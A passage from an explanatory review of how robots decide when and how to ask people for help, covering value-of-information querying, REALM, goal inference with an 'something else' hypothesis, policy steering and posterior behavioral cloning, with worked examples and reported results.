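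| Deviation from preferred speed (%) | 7.9 | 14.7 | 11.3 |
| "Asked at the important decision points" (1–7) | 5.3 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

The uncertainty rule mostly repeated the same questions, perhaps because an answer about two actions doesn't necessarily reduce the uncertainty that triggered the question. EVOI's advantage was less clear on other measures. For example, the car kept to people's preferred lanes significantly better with EVOI than with random questions, but not significantly better than with the uncertainty rule.

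Robot arms are harder because their actions are continuous. When the arm isn't asking a question, it averages the actions that the policies for the different tasks recommend. If the goal is equally likely to be on the left or the right, the averaged action pushes the cup between the two. EVOI still beat the alternatives in a simulated pushing task. Myers and colleagues also ran the method on a physical Fetch arm, but a simulated expert answered the questions, so that test provides little evidence of how people would cope.

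Using this method with a large imitation-trained policy would take further work. EVOI needs an estimate of how valuable each action is under each task, but imitation learning supplies only the actions. The method also assumes that the person's task comes from the range used in training.

### Choosing the kind of help

*REALM* (Hagenow and Shah, 2025) needs no reward model. It samples 50 possible futures from an imitation-trained diffusion policy and estimates how much entropy would remain in the policy's actions after each kind of human help. The person can choose between a few paths, correct the movement in the direction where the samples vary most, or take over the controls. To estimate the entropy left after the person chooses a path, it groups the samples into clusters and averages the entropy within them. If the person takes over, the remaining entropy comes only from their own imprecision.

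Each option m then gets the score

V(m) = λ_m · (h_max − h_m)/(h_max − h_min)

where h_m is the remaining entropy and h_max and h_min are the largest and smallest values considered possible. The factor λ_m is lower for help that takes more effort. Hagenow and Shah used 1 for no help, 0.954 for a choice, 0.885 for a correction and 0.862 for taking over.

For example, suppose a gripper can move anywhere along a 64 cm line and a person can place it to within a 2 cm range. If positions are measured in centimetres and all positions in a range are equally likely, h_max is 6 bits and h_min is 1 bit. The table leaves out corrections because, with only one direction, they would amount to taking over.

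| Sampled positions | No help | Choice of two | Taking over |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 2 cm range | **1.00** | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Two separate 2 cm ranges | 0.80 | **0.95** | 0.86 |
| The whole 64 cm | 0.00 | 0.19 | **0.86** |

A choice between two options removes at most one bit, so it is useful only when little uncertainty would remain afterwards.

In simulated navigation, REALM chose correctly in 86% of timesteps that needed no help, 81% that needed a correction and 87% that needed a takeover. It also recognised every junction that called for a choice. Ten people used REALM on a physical robot that had to pick up a part, fit it into a jig and drop it in the right bin. Compared with a system that could only request a takeover, REALM needed significantly less time and human input, and seven of the ten people preferred it.

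However, REALM's entropy measures the spread of one policy's actions, not uncertainty about what the person wants. REALM can therefore miss mistakes the policy makes confidently, and it can request help when the choice is between two safe paths. Hagenow and Shah acknowledge the unnecessary requests but argue that they require little effort. Their physical test also favoured the method, because the robot had no camera and the person could always see the information it lacked.

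### When the person's goal isn't on the list

Other recent systems do keep a posterior over what the person wants. They start with a list of possible goals and update each one's probability with Bayes' rule after the person acts. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) averages the likelihood of an action over several policies for each goal, since people can pursue the same goal in different ways. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a language model generates plausible actions for each goal, and the robot compares them with what the person did. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) combines an operator's commands with their gaze and passes the result to a planner.

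However, these posteriors can be confidently wrong. *Model-Free Runtime Measurement of Task-Relevant Information* (2026) reports a test of a Bayesian goal estimator in which the operator switched goals. At the start of all 60 test periods, the estimator ranked the wrong goal highest, and in 42 of them it gave that goal a probability above 0.7. It recovered as evidence accumulated, but a robot that asked only when entropy was high might not have asked at first.

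Old evidence causes part of this problem. If each of ten movements favours the first goal by 3 to 1, the odds reach 59,049 to 1, and it takes ten equally clear movements towards the second goal to bring them back to even. *I've Changed My Mind* (2025) addresses this by steering the person towards places where their next action reveals their goal, and by treating an unexpected action there as a sign that the goal has changed. But the method assumes that its list of goals is complete.

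One remedy for an incomplete list of goals is to add a hypothesis, "something else", that predicts every action equally well. Suppose there are three goals, four possible actions and a prior of 1/4 on each of the four hypotheses. The person then takes three actions, each with a probability of only 0.1 under every goal. The probability of "something else" rises to 0.84, and the entropy falls from 2 bits to 0.89. The robot should ask for help even though its entropy has fallen, so it has to monitor the probability of "something else" separately.

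The robot can then learn the missing goal. Brown's *Leveraging Human Input to Enable Robust AI Systems* describes a system that assists when it is confident of the person's intent and otherwise hands over control. It requests demonstrations of the new intent, learns a reward from them and adds it to the list. The robot may still lack the skill to reach the new goal.

### Steering the policy and widening its actions

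Once a robot has a belief about what someone wants, it has to change the large policy's behaviour accordingly. *Inference-Time Robot Behavior Steering through Physically-Aware Reconfiguration of Task-Structure* (2026) expresses this as

p(τ | φ) ∝ p_D(τ) · p(φ | τ)

Here p_D(τ) is the probability that the original policy produces behaviour τ, and p(φ | τ) measures how well τ fits the preference φ. The user supplies φ, but an engineer could in principle average over a posterior on φ instead. If the original policy passes a post on either side equally often and the fit is 0.9 for left and 0.1 for right, the steered policy goes left 90% of the time. If the original policy never goes left, the product for left is zero, so the steered policy never goes left either, even when the preference is certain.

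Policies trained on few demonstrations often have such gaps. Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, address them during training, so that reinforcement learning can later improve the policy. Suppose an expert faced a situation n times and took action a on n_a of them. Ordinary imitation gives a probability of n_a/n. With A possible actions and a uniform prior over the expert's behaviour, the posterior average is

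(n_a + 1)/(n + A)

If the expert could go left or right and went left all three times, imitation never goes right, while the posterior average goes right 20% of the time. If the expert went left on all of 98 visits, this falls to 1%. The posterior average therefore tries alternatives mainly where the demonstrations leave the expert's behaviour uncertain.

For continuous actions, Wagenmaker and colleagues approximate the posterior with an ensemble of simple predictors (five in the LIBERO experiments), each trained on a random resample of the demonstrations. The covariance of the ensemble's predictions determines how much noise to add to each demonstrated action when training the main diffusion policy. The robot doesn't need the ensemble after training.

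They then recorded runs of the finished policy, trained a second network to estimate which actions lead to success, and had the robot choose the best of several sampled actions. The table gives average success on 16 LIBERO tasks.

| Training of the original policy | Before (%) | After 1,000 runs (%) | After 2,000 runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary imitation | 22.2 | 33.1 | 36.3 |
| Equal noise everywhere | 20.9 | 43.1 | 47.6 |
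| Posterior noise | 23.5 | 55.1 | 63.4 |

Adding the same amount of noise everywhere accounts for about 11 of the 27 points gained over ordinary imitation after 2,000 runs, so most of the gain depends on where the noise is added. On a physical arm trained on ten demonstrations, successes at putting corn in a pot rose from 7 to 13 out of 20 with posterior noise and from 3 to 5 with ordinary imitation. The advantage disappears with enough data. In one simulated task, it was large with 30 demonstrations and gone with 50.

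Wagenmaker and colleagues didn't test whether a robot can use the wider spread of actions to decide when to ask for help. This spread should reflect missing knowledge better than an ordinary policy's does, but it still includes variation in the expert's own actions. The noise also applies only to situations in the demonstrations. If no demonstration included a trolley, the policy isn't trained to vary its actions when one blocks the way.
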